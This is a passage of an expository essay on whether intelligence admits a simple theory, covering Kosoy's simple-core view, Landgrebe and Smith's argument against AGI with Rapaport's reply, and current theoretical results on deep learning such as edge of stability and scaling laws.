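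Suppose the general algorithm takes 1,000 bits, while life on the savannah requires 100 separate tricks of 30 bits each. A search that chose every bit at random would be 2²⁰⁰⁰ times as likely to find the general algorithm as to find all the tricks together. But evolution keeps what works, so it can find the tricks one at a time, in about 100 × 2³⁰, or 10¹¹, attempts. The general algorithm would take about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts if it were useless until complete, so evolution would be likely to find it only if parts of it were useful on their own.

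This fits better with the view, proposed by a commenter on Kosoy's essay, that intelligence consists of many innovations, each of which helps a little with a fairly broad range of tasks. The commenter argued that the human body has no simple core either, but that fingers, elbows and a flexible spine are useful for nearly everything people do with it. Kosoy replied that a spine with jointed limbs and fingers is a simple core, and that everything else mostly makes it more efficient. Kosoy found the commenter's view of intelligence plausible, but suggested that only a few innovations would matter if one ignored polynomial differences in running time and logarithmic factors in regret. A theory can reasonably ignore these, but an animal cannot, because on an input of size 1,000, an algorithm that takes n³ steps is a million times slower than one that takes n steps.

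The journey to the Moon is good evidence that human intelligence isn't a collection of narrow tricks, but it hardly shows whether intelligence has a single core or consists of many broadly useful innovations. The journey also took hundreds of thousands of people, who used several centuries of written mathematics and physics. For most of our species' history, people with much the same brains built nothing comparable. A theory of intelligence therefore has to explain how people accumulate knowledge, which one person's learning algorithm may not explain. Success in a new environment also doesn't prove that a simple theory exists. Ngo noted that animals can be fit in environments they did not evolve in. European rabbits overran Australia, but nobody takes this as evidence that a simple equation describes their fitness.

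### Minds as complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a stronger claim than Ngo, that artificial general intelligence is impossible. They argue that human-level AI would require software that emulates the human neurocognitive system, and that this would need a mathematical model able to predict the system's behavior. But the brain is a complex system, which they say no mathematics can model in this way.

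They call a system complex if, among other things, its behaviour depends on more than its last step or two and averages cannot describe it without losing information. They also argue that the error in any approximate model grows exponentially. An error of one part in a million that doubles every day becomes as large as the predicted quantity after 20 days. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately postpones this by only ten days.

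Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that Landgrebe and Smith confuse two meanings of "cannot". They show at most that nobody knows how to model complex systems fully with existing mathematics. Showing that nobody ever could would require a proof like the one for the halting problem, and they offer none. They cite the opinions of Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg that the necessary revolution in mathematics will never come, but calculus was developed even though hunter-gatherers could not have imagined it.

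Rapaport also denies that AI needs a perfect model of the brain. People drive cars without predicting traffic exactly, and a hot-air balloonist who tried to track every atom of the gas would only be distracted. A program could also do the same tasks as a person by a different method. Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that nobody can reach the Moon because no ladder is long enough.

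These replies seem sufficient. Besides, a theory of intelligence has to prove how well agents can choose, which doesn't require predicting any particular mind. Goemans and Williamson's method for maximum cut, for example, finds a cut that is on average at least 0.878 times the maximum size, although nobody can predict which cut the random plane will produce. Landgrebe and Smith's argument is more of a problem when applied to the agent's environment. An agent that can't predict the weather a month ahead needs guarantees that hold even when its model describes only part of the world. Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism is meant to provide them.

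### What theorists can explain about deep learning

Neural networks are a good test of whether a messy system can have a theory, because researchers can record every weight and repeat every experiment. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that such a theory is emerging. They call it "learning mechanics" and expect it to resemble physics, with accurate predictions of averages rather than worst-case guarantees.

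Some simplified networks can already be solved exactly. In a *deep linear network*, each layer only multiplies its input by a table of numbers. The smallest example multiplies its input by two adjustable weights, w₁ and w₂. If the weights start out equal and the correct multiplier is s, the product a = w₁w₂ changes during training at the rate

da/dt = 2a(s − a).

Suppose a larger network has to learn two independent patterns of strengths 2 and 1, both starting at a = 0.001. By time 1.9 it has learned half of the stronger pattern but only about 4 per cent of the weaker one. It has learned half of the weaker pattern by time 3.5. Networks with nonlinear layers also often learn simpler patterns first, though theorists cannot describe their training as exactly.

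Theory also explains a regularity called the *edge of stability*. Each step of gradient descent moves a network's weights downhill on the loss, which measures the network's error, by an amount proportional to the learning rate η. In a simple valley with curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ, so the weights get closer only if λ is below 2/η. If η is 0.01, this boundary is 200. A curvature of 190 gives a factor of −0.9, so the weights jump from side to side but get closer to the bottom, while a curvature of 210 gives −1.1, so they move further away.

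In experiments that use all the data at every step, the largest curvature typically rises to about 2/η and stays there. It stops rising because the growing oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions, but no one has yet explained why it rises in the first place for realistic networks.

The most useful result for builders is that they can tune the learning rate on a small network and use nearly the same setting for a large one. The best learning rate normally changes with the width of the network, so engineers would have to repeat expensive trials on large models. Theorists studied what happens as the width tends to infinity and found a way to scale the weights and learning rates so that the best setting hardly changes. This is a good example of theory helping builders, but it came from studying neural networks, not from an abstract theory of agents.

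As engineers add computing power, data or parameters, a network's loss falls according to a power law. If the loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is computing power, ten times as much computing power reduces it by about 11 per cent. Researchers can measure the exponent and extrapolate from it, but Simon and colleagues report that no theory can reliably predict it for realistic networks. Researchers also lack a general account of why training favours simple functions and which features of natural data make learning possible.

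*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, finds limits in each existing approach. For instance, theories that treat a network's internal features as fixed don't explain how it learns new ones. Traditional measures of a model's capacity don't fully explain why networks that fit their training data perfectly can still do well on new data.

Simon and colleagues expect theorists to answer the main open questions within the next decade. They note that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop, and that the most successful neural networks are recent. Their case for a theory is strongest where different networks behave alike. For example, image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random input, which suggests that their behaviour depends mainly on a few shared features or on the data. The similarity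 also gives some support to the idea of a simple core, at least for learning. A short training procedure can produce very different abilities from different data, although the resulting network may contain billions of numbers that nobody can summarise.

An average-case theory of this sort could explain why training usually works but still not guarantee what a trained agent will do in a new situation. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, *Learning Theory*, notes that no concise theory yet predicts the results of training, and asks for guarantees for agents that can run on the largest existing computers. Citing Kosoy, it also asks whether there is a simplicity-based prior for which finding both the best plan and its expected regret is strongly feasible. The institute says it knows of no earlier work on this question.
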